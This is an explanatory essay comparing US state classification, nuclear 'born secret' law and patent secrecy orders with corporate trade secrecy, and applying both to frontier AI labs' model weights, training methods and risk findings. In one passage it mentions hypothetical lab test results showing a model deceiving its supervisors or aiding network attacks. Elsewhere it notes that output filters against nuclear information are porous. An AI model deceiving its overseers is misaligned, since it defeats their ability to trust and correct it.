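# State classification and corporate trade secrecy in dangerous technologies, and which of them frontier AI labs resemble

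## What state classification and corporate trade secrecy are

State classification is the system by which a government formally marks information as secret for national security reasons and places legal duties on everyone it gives access to. Corporate trade secrecy is a firm's use of law and private contracts to keep valuable knowledge from its competitors. The US government classifies nuclear weapon designs, military plans and intelligence sources, while US companies use trade secrecy to protect manufacturing processes, source code and customer lists. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are private firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, a technology that many people consider as dangerous as a weapon.

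### The origins of nuclear secrecy

American scientists sought secrecy about nuclear research before their government did. In December 1938, experiments in Berlin by the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, and physicists soon saw that a bomb might be possible. From February 1939, Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, tried to persuade American, British and French colleagues to stop publishing on fission. The effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. When Szilard and others raised the matter with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral there suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

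Szilard and others held back several papers, including one with measurements suggesting that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a small group of researchers and promised authors that their papers would eventually appear under their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

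State secrecy followed quickly. The National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists that President Roosevelt approved in the same month, adopted compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that access to one task gave no access to another. According to Quist, the committee did this largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, and its secretary later judged such rigid division unnecessary. The Army took over the bomb program in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Project staff could have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as the job required.

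Groves did not get his way entirely. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, won regular meetings at Los Alamos where the heads of research divisions could talk across specialties, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Even so, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps only 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working toward an atomic weapon. As success neared, Groves counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of the project.

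After the war Congress had to decide whether wartime nuclear secrecy should continue in peacetime. The first draft of the new law, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found that line hard to draw. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada, and doubts about whether the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, pushed them toward tighter control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the whole field and created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material they need, and generating power from that material. Such information is called "born secret" because it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced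 it.

The 1946 Act also required contractors to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had found that access would not endanger the country.

Eight years later Congress loosened the system. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly nations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data, though it now named weapon design, and made the data easier to access and release. The commission introduced a limited "L" clearance alongside the full "Q" clearance, and in 1955 it began issuing permits that let businesses use Restricted Data for civil purposes. The 1954 Act, with later amendments, still governs nuclear secrets. The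 Department of Energy has administered Restricted Data since 1977.

### Classification by executive order

Most other government secrets rest on presidential orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) traces the practice to March 1940, when Roosevelt authorized officials to protect information about military and naval installations. Before the New Deal, military regulations had governed such protection. Roosevelt cited a specific statute as his authority, and later presidents have also relied on the Constitution. The Supreme Court has remarked more than once that the president's power over such information comes mainly from the role of commander in chief. It has never directly decided how far Congress may limit that power, though it has suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures. The rules have often changed when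 a new president took office.

The current rules are unusually old by that standard. President Obama signed *Executive Order 13526* on December 29, 2009, and it was still in force in the second half of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, confirmed in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that the order defines the rules. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute called for Congress to set classification standards by statute because executive orders still governed almost the whole system outside nuclear weapons.

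Under the order, information becomes classified only when an official with written authority decides to classify it. The government must own the information, control it, or have commissioned it. It must also fall into one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who significantly doubts the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

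The expected damage sets the level:

| Level | Damage that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to the national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The order defines "damage to the national security" as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States. It contains no scale for separating serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so the choice of classification level depends heavily on the official's judgment.

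A person who wants to read classified information ordinarily needs a security clearance, which means that the government has investigated their background and decided they may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government and have a need-to-know, meaning that an official has determined that they require the specific information for lawful government work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines therefore has no right to open a Top Secret file on satellites. A few senior officials can create special access programs, which restrict exceptionally vulnerable information to a smaller group under stricter rules.

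### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

No official has to approve a trade secret. Its owner decides what to protect, keeps it from others and, if somebody takes it, asks a court to agree that it qualified. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers every form of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including formulas, prototypes, methods and computer code. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western states, divides the legal test into elements that a firm has to satisfy together:

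- The information is actually secret. Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

"Reasonable measures" can include locked rooms, passwords and limits on which employees see a file. A company that leaves its formula on a public website has no trade secret in it, however much the formula is worth. The law also does not give an owner a monopoly on the idea, so a competitor who reaches the same result through independent research may use it. This is the largest practical difference between a trade secret and a patent.

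American trade secret law is both state and federal. State law is older, and nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, with separate offenses for theft that benefits a foreign government and for ordinary commercial theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners a right to sue in federal court. The two federal laws define a trade secret so similarly that IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016) predicted that judges in the new civil cases would look first to decisions under the criminal statute.

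Companies also use contracts to protect information. In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a person promises not to reveal specified information. If they break that promise, the company may be able to sue for breach of contract without proving every element of a trade secret, so an NDA can cover information whose commercial value is doubtful. An NDA also helps show that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. But it binds only the people who sign it, so the company must rely on trade secret law against anyone else who obtains the information.

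Neither tool gives an employer ownership of everything an employee knows. According to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, the Economic Espionage Act does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and abilities. Specific facts can be protected, however, and under the Ninth Circuit instruction even information an employee has only memorized may be a trade secret. An AI researcher who changes jobs may take years of experience in training large models, but the exact settings of the former employer's latest training run could still belong to that employer. Much of what matters in AI research falls between those two cases.

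### What a frontier AI lab has to hide

The most concentrated secret in a frontier AI lab is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A lab may spend a great deal of money and computing power to produce them, but they are stored as computer files, and whoever copies the files has the model. A thief still needs powerful computers to run it, though far fewer than the lab used to train it. A stolen bomb design, by contrast, is of little use without uranium or plutonium. After the Second World War, some American officials proposed controlling the material and letting the knowledge spread. Shapin quotes Wellerstein's explanation that this appealed because facts and plans are easy to transmit and conceal, unlike thousands of tons of ore. Model weights resemble the facts and plans in this respect.

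Training methods are a second kind of secret. They include the choice and preparation of data, the design of the model, and the adjustments that make a large training run succeed, some of which exist mainly as staff's working knowledge. Labs also have unreleased models, whose existence and abilities may be unknown outside the company. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

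Trade secret law covers evidence about risk less clearly. A lab may have test results showing that a model can help an attacker break into computer networks, or that it deceives the people supervising it. Such results can have commercial value, for example when they reveal how the model works or would save a rival from repeating a costly failure. Results that would only embarrass the company lack the independent economic value the law requires. But a court may never decide which results qualify, because an employee who has signed a broad NDA is likely to stay quiet either way.

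A frontier lab's secrets begin as trade secrets. Executive Order 13526 does not ordinarily cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers, because the government does not own or control that information and did not commission it. A lab enters the classified system when it works on a government contract or accepts classified information from an agency. Restricted Data is the exception, since private parties can create it without government involvement.

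### What each system is for

Shapin writes that companies keep secrets to protect profits, while the official reason for state secrets is the welfare of the nation. The Obama administration's classification order reflects this difference by forbidding officials to classify information in order to "restrain competition." Companies usually keep trade secrets to hold competitors back.

Neither classification nor trade secrecy is designed to tell the public about danger. The classification order opens with a statement that citizens should know what their government is doing, and in 1954 Congress listed "public understanding" among the reasons to release nuclear information. These are reasons to limit secrecy, but they do not oblige an official to publish a hazard whose disclosure would harm national defense. Trade secret law contains no general duty to publish hazards either, so any duty a company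 has to report a danger comes from other laws, such as product safety or securities regulation.

The systems also differ in how long a secret lasts by default. Information classified under the executive order is given an end date from the start and is supposed to be declassified automatically when that date arrives. Restricted Data and trade secrets have no fixed term.

| | State classification | Corporate trade secrecy |
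|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13526; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for Restricted Data | State law; Economic Espionage Act of 1996; Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016; NDAs |
| Owner | The government owns or controls the information, or had it produced; Restricted Data can also originate in private hands | The company or person with rights in the information |
| Purpose | To prevent harm to national defense and foreign relations | To preserve an advantage over competitors |
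| Default duration | 10 years if the official can set no earlier date, or up to 25 for more sensitive information; no fixed term for Restricted Data | No fixed term; protection lasts while the information meets the legal test |

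## What information each regime can make secret

### Original and derivative classification

Under Executive Order 13526, information first becomes classified when one identifiable official decides to classify it, a step called original classification. Only the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing may make this decision. An official who skips the yearly training on classification is supposed to lose the power until they complete it.

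Suppose an Air Force laboratory measures the distance at which radar can detect a new aircraft. An official authorized to classify information checks that the measurement meets the order's tests of ownership and subject matter, and classifies it as Secret if they can describe serious damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The official marks the document with that level, their own name or identifier, the reason, and a date or event for declassification. The agency also marks which portions are classified. A contractor's engineer who makes a similar finding cannot classify it, but must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

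Most classified documents never go through this process. If an analyst copies the detection distance into a briefing, the briefing becomes Secret because its source was Secret. This is called derivative classification, and it requires no special authority. The analyst copies the source's marking or follows a classification guide, an approved list of which facts about a program are secret and at what level. In 2015 the government recorded 53,425 new classification decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones, according to figures Shapin cites. One official's judgment about damage can therefore determine the classification of many documents whose writers never consider the damage themselves.

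The Obama administration's order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and from using classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But they may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something damaging that the separate facts do not. Trade secret law similarly lets a company protect a combination of well-known techniques, provided that its competitors do not know the combination.

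### Information that is born secret

Information becomes Restricted Data without any official's decision. Quist explains that under the Atomic Energy Act the government can declassify Restricted Data but cannot create the classification itself by designating information as such. The Act does not forbid private people to create Restricted Data, but it does forbid them to communicate it to anyone who lacks authorization. Quist points out that a person could create Restricted Data and then be barred from possessing it for lack of a clearance or a need-to-know.

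The Department of Energy has added a step to this process for private work. Under § 1045.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. It first used this procedure in June 2001, for information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes. The procedure fits awkwardly with the Act, because data that was secret from the start should not need a signature to make it secret. The Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data contains no such step, so an author who publishes before the Secretary has decided cannot safely assume that the information is unrestricted.

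For decades private parties complied when the government objected. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at the commission's request.

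### United States v. The Progressive

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, hired Howard Morland to write about the factories that made nuclear weapons. Morland was a freelance writer who wanted the United States to give up those weapons. He had no clearance and had taken only a few science courses in college. Morland (2005) describes how he worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb. A student at a physics seminar in Alabama gave him the first clue. Morland compared encyclopedia articles on the bomb, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent it. He also interviewed scientists and took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. He worked out the design in November, when a veteran of the Manhattan Project looked at the drawing printed with Teller's article and mentioned a part that it lacked.

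In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

Robert Warren, the federal judge in Milwaukee who heard the case, granted a preliminary injunction in late March. A judge may issue this temporary order when one side is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and combine them. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, but would not let anyone build one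 in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists.

American courts presume that an order against publication, known as a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the Papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He reasoned that a wrongful ban would seriously infringe free speech but a later court could correct it, while a wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He also said that this danger would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. On that reasoning, a judge could also stop publication about another technology if the harm was direct, immediate and irreparable.

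The injunction did not keep the bomb design secret. In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on hydrogen bomb tests openly shelved in the Los Alamos library. The government said it had released the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator with his own account of the design. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped the case as moot. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit simply dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

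Redacted court papers from the lawsuit also helped Morland correct his misunderstanding of how energy passes from one part of the bomb to the other. According to Shapin, the Atomic Energy Commission had already found in the 1940s that censoring a private article confirmed that it contained real secrets, so the commission's usual answer became "no comment."

No appeals court has ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. Courts have also not settled whether the government may block an article that draws mostly on public facts, or the separate First Amendment question of whether it may punish the author after publication. Warren's opinion is a trial judge's preliminary ruling that no other court has to follow, although Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes it as a continuing precedent for classification cases.

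### Fundamental research

Outside nuclear weapons research, the government has promised to leave most university science open. The promise followed several years of conflict over research that was sensitive but unclassified. In February 1980, for example, the Commerce Department made the organizers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. Other foreign participants had to agree not to share what they heard with people from the Soviet bloc.

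National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. When national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency is supposed to classify it, and to decide whether classification is needed before awarding the grant. If the research is not classified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except where a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

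The directive is a presidential policy that a later president can change, and its exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act untouched. Its definition excludes proprietary research. The directive therefore covers a university group's federally funded research on how language models learn, but not the same research by a company that funds it privately and keeps the results secret.

### What trade secrecy cannot cover

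A trade secret gives its owner rights only against people who obtain or use it wrongfully. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as "improper means." It excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how a lawfully obtained product was made). A chemist may buy a competitor's paint, analyze it and sell a copy, unless a patent or contract prevents it. Departing employees may also take their general skill with them, according to the Justice Department's manual.

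Publication destroys a trade secret, even when the person who published it broke the law. The owner can sue that person for damages but usually cannot stop everyone else from using information that has become generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the code had spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. Under Executive Order 13526, by contrast, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so an official may have to keep protecting a document that newspapers have printed.

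Distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another, is a hard case for trade secret law. A rival could pay for access to a lab's model, send it millions of questions and train a new model on the answers without ever seeing the lab's model weights or training code. This looks like reverse engineering, because the rival is studying a product that the lab sells, and the lab provided every answer voluntarily.

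The lab could reply that a customer who buys paint owns it, while a customer of an AI service only gets access, under terms that commonly forbid using the answers to build a competing model. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but it may not count as improper means, because a promise not to compete differs from a promise to keep a secret. The lab's position is stronger if the rival opened accounts under false names, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The lab could also cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a program collected millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request them one at a time. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public.

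But Compulife could point to a secret database that the defendants had partly copied. In a distillation case, the secret is harder to identify. The new model has different weights, its developer may still not know how the lab trained the original, and every customer can see the original's abilities. A lab would have a stronger claim if its rival had extracted something it normally hides, such as the model's full step-by-step reasoning.

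### The same discovery under both regimes

If a retired physicist worked out an unpublished principle of bomb design from textbooks, the executive order would not cover it, because the government would neither own nor control the work. The Atomic Energy Act would, because the principle concerns the design of nuclear weapons. The physicist would break no law by thinking of the principle, but posting it online could be a crime if the physicist had reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It would be no defense that government scientists had found the same principle decades earlier, or that the physicist had never seen their work. In a similar case in 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that the government classified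 the design and made it illegal to distribute.

Suppose an engineer at one AI lab discovers through experiments that presenting training data in a certain order makes a model much more capable, and a competing lab has secretly used the same method for a year. The engineer's employer may use the method, and if it also keeps it secret, both labs can hold the same trade secret. The employer may instead publish the method without liability, which would end the competitor's secret. The competitor could sue only if the employer obtained the method from it by improper means, for instance through a former employee, so the engineer's dated records of the experiments would be important evidence of independent discovery.

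Even if the training method were dangerous, the government would have no born secret doctrine to apply to it. To keep the method secret, the government would need another legal power, such as a secrecy order on a patent application, or a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

### Whether an AI model can be Restricted Data

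An AI model could come under the existing Act if it can produce nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, use the *Progressive* case to argue that a model may well be communicating Restricted Data if it gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb. They see a high chance of liability even if the model assembled the answer from public sources.

Zhang and Henderson treat a model's weights separately from its outputs. If a developer publicly releases the weights and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves may have been born secret from the moment training encoded the information, though perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would count. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson consider released weights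 the more urgent problem because a developer cannot recall them.

The wording of the law gives Zhang and Henderson's argument some support. As Shapin notes, the 1946 Act covered any document, plan, instrument or information "involving or incorporating restricted data," which is broad enough to include a computer file. But the distinction between open and closed models is hard to fit to the statute, which defines Restricted Data by its subject. A filter does not change what a file contains. If released weights hold a bomb secret, so does an identical copy on a company's private server, where employees without clearances work on it every day. A filter is more relevant to whether the company has *communicated* the secret, but even there it gives limited protection, since Zhang and Henderson themselves call such safeguards "fairly porous."

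It is also unclear whether a model contains everything it can work out. If its training data included a secret design and it can recite that design, the weights store the information in some form. A model that derives the same design from ordinary physics is more like the retired physicist, whose knowledge of physics was not Restricted Data before the discovery. On that view, the secret first exists in the output. Researchers would often struggle to tell the two cases apart because they cannot simply read a design off the weights.

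The *Progressive* case is also weaker support than Zhang and Henderson suggest. They describe Morland's information as publicly available, but Warren found that key concepts in the article were not public, so his ruling does not show that a model breaks the law when it repeats public information. The Department of Energy's rule is another obstacle, because privately made weights would be Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decided so in writing. A public notice of that decision might also alert foreign governments that the model was worth stealing.

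A prosecutor would also have to show that the company had reason to believe the information would be used to harm the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings could help prove this. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. But a general warning is weak evidence that a company knew about a particular secret, and using warnings this way would give developers a reason to stop publishing them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that controls on later steps toward a weapon may matter more.

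## Government orders that make private research secret

Outside nuclear technology, the US government's most direct power to silence a private inventor comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act lets defense agencies stop the Patent Office from publishing a patent application, and an applicant who then reveals the invention commits a crime. Congress first allowed such secrecy orders in the First World War and revived them in 1940. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law review note on private inventors, Congress made the authority for them permanent when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the legal state of war that kept existing orders in force.

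### From patent application to secrecy order

To get a patent, an inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Because that explanation could help a foreign army, the Patent Office screens applications before it publishes them. According to a court filing by the examiners' union, only 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this work, as a side duty, and they spend little more than two minutes on each application (described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025).

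The examiners look for technologies on the Patent Security Category Review List, which is classified. The latest edition the government has released in readable form dates from 1971. Nestor notes that it included solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents.

The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out both procedures. If the government has an interest, the head of the agency concerned can require a secrecy order if, in their opinion, publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If it has none, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defense agencies and must issue an order if one of them concludes that publication "would be detrimental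 to the national security." Lawyers call this second type a John Doe order.

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) collects the military services' views on patent applications that go to the Defense Department and sends back a single recommendation, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*. DTSA also handles secrecy orders from abroad. Under a NATO agreement, an application that is secret in one member country can automatically receive a matching order when the inventor files it in another.

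The legal test for a secrecy order is looser than the test for classification. It requires only an agency's opinion, not a description of the expected damage, and an order can cover an invention that a private person developed alone.

The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of order:

- Type 1 blocks disclosures that would amount to an illegal export but otherwise leaves the applicant as free as possible to use the information. It also permits patent applications in certain foreign countries.
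- Type 2 requires the applicant to protect classified technical data in the application like any other classified material.
- Type 3 is a general order for cases that the other types do not fit, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

An order lasts one year, but the agency can keep renewing it as long as it finds that the national interest requires secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that publishes the Patent Office's figures, has noted that agencies renew most orders year after year. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without annual renewal, as they did until 1979 under President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration.

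### What an inventor can do about an order

An applicant can ask the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order or to permit disclosure to particular people. The office forwards the request to the defense agency, so the officials who wanted secrecy usually decide whether to end it. The applicant can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed because applicants may not know why an agency objected to their invention.

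Few applicants challenge a secrecy order. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions developed with government support. This is probably part of the reason, because a military contractor has less reason to object than an inventor who hoped to sell to the public.

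Inventors can claim compensation only once the Patent Office finds the invention otherwise ready for a patent. The agency can then negotiate a settlement, or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the applicant to sue for the rest. In 1980 a House committee called this right "more illusory than real." The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists the case of Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who sought compensation from the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015. Such claims are hard to prove because inventors have to show what they would have earned from a product they could not offer to customers.

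An applicant who knowingly violates a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation. For an invention made in the United States, the inventor needs a license to file in another country until six months after filing at home. Under the U.S. Code, an inventor who willfully evades this screening by filing abroad first faces the same criminal penalties.

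John Doe orders may violate the First Amendment because they forbid people to publish their own ideas. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought them especially open to challenge as prior restraints but knew of no such case in court. Nestor argues that inventors have trouble getting a hearing. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and an inventor may lose standing to sue once the agency lifts the order. The constitutional question therefore remains unsettled, as it does for privately created Restricted Data.

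### How many inventions are under orders

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Patent Office issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New John Doe orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 49 |
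| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The figures for 2025 are less certain because they come from secondary sources. *Your patent sucks*, a video program about patents, gives the total and the number of John Doe orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online article dated 2024 but evidently updated since, gives the same total and reports 102 new orders and 30 cancellations. Those changes account exactly for the rise from the 2024 total.

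Most of the increase in 2024 came from the armed services. The Navy's new orders rose from 55 to 168 and the Air Force's from 43 to 113. Type 2 orders for classified information, excluding those of foreign origin, rose from 8 to 94. The examiners' union said in its 2025 filing that only about 50 applications a year end up under an order, which was roughly true in 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024. The low figure helped the union's argument that national security is a minor part of the office's work. Even 356 orders are only about one per 1,700 applications, based on the union's estimate of 600,000 applications a year.

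The number of John Doe orders has changed erratically. *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (Federation of American Scientists, 2007) counted 53 in fiscal 2007. The number fell to 21 in 2013 and rose to 43 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Since then it has been 29, 1, 25, and then zero in the year when agencies imposed the most orders. The published figures do not explain the zero. Agencies may have found nothing to block in purely private applications that year, or the office may have changed how it records a government interest. The zero covers only new orders, so John Doe orders from earlier years may still be in force.

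### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

During the Second World War, the Patent Office put roughly one application in 25 under a secrecy order. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that program to measure how forced secrecy affects later research. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on technologies from radar to synthetic rubber, and on November 30, 1945, it canceled nearly all those still in force. An order issued in 1940 could therefore last five years, while one issued in early 1945 lasted months.

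Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. But how long an invention stayed secret depended largely on when the inventor had applied for a patent, so Gross could instead compare long and short periods of secrecy, adjusting for technical field and filing year.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, excluding the Manhattan Project. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The comparison group included 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. Gross measured later invention by whether newer patents cited each patent.

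Among firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940. Gross found no such difference for government research contractors, who could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years later. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the ideas permanently.

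Firms with a high share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or just patented less and kept more trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they invented less, because large firms reacted less even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrecy.

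The orders seem to have kept information out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This evidence cannot separate the effect of the orders from that of the military classification also in force, and it would not show whether spies secretly passed copied applications to foreign governments. The orders' effects on invention may be smaller today, when orders are much rarer and fall mainly on military work.

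### The cryptography orders of 1978

In April 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had secrecy orders placed on two inventions by people outside the government. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for encrypting computer data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had used their own money to develop an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios.

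The government lifted both orders that year. It lifted Davida's in June, after his chancellor protested publicly that it violated academic freedom, and Nicolai's in October, after Nicolai also took the dispute to the press. Publicity probably worked faster for both than a lawsuit would have. It is less likely to help an inventor who has no university's support or whose invention sounds like a weapon.

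A secrecy order would also have come too late to contain the most important cryptographic invention of the period. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, an encryption method that later became standard on the internet. They circulated a technical memo, and *Scientific American* described the method that August, months before they applied for a patent.

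The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a way to review research before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that recommended a voluntary scheme in 1981. Researchers would send papers on cryptography to the NSA, which could ask for changes. If a researcher and the agency disagreed, a committee would advise, but the researcher could still publish. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he opposed even voluntary restraints.

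The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers in 1940, since both relied on scientists' consent. But Breit's colleagues feared a German bomb and had largely agreed among themselves to keep quiet. Many cryptographers in 1981 wanted to protect private communications, including from governments, so they had less reason to accept an intelligence agency's judgment.

### Private nuclear research

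The government could make private nuclear research secret without a patent application, because it could rely on the born secret doctrine. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which moves the heavier atoms outward. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than the huge diffusion plants that the United States used in the 1960s. The four companies that gave up private centrifuge research in that decade never tested the doctrine in court.

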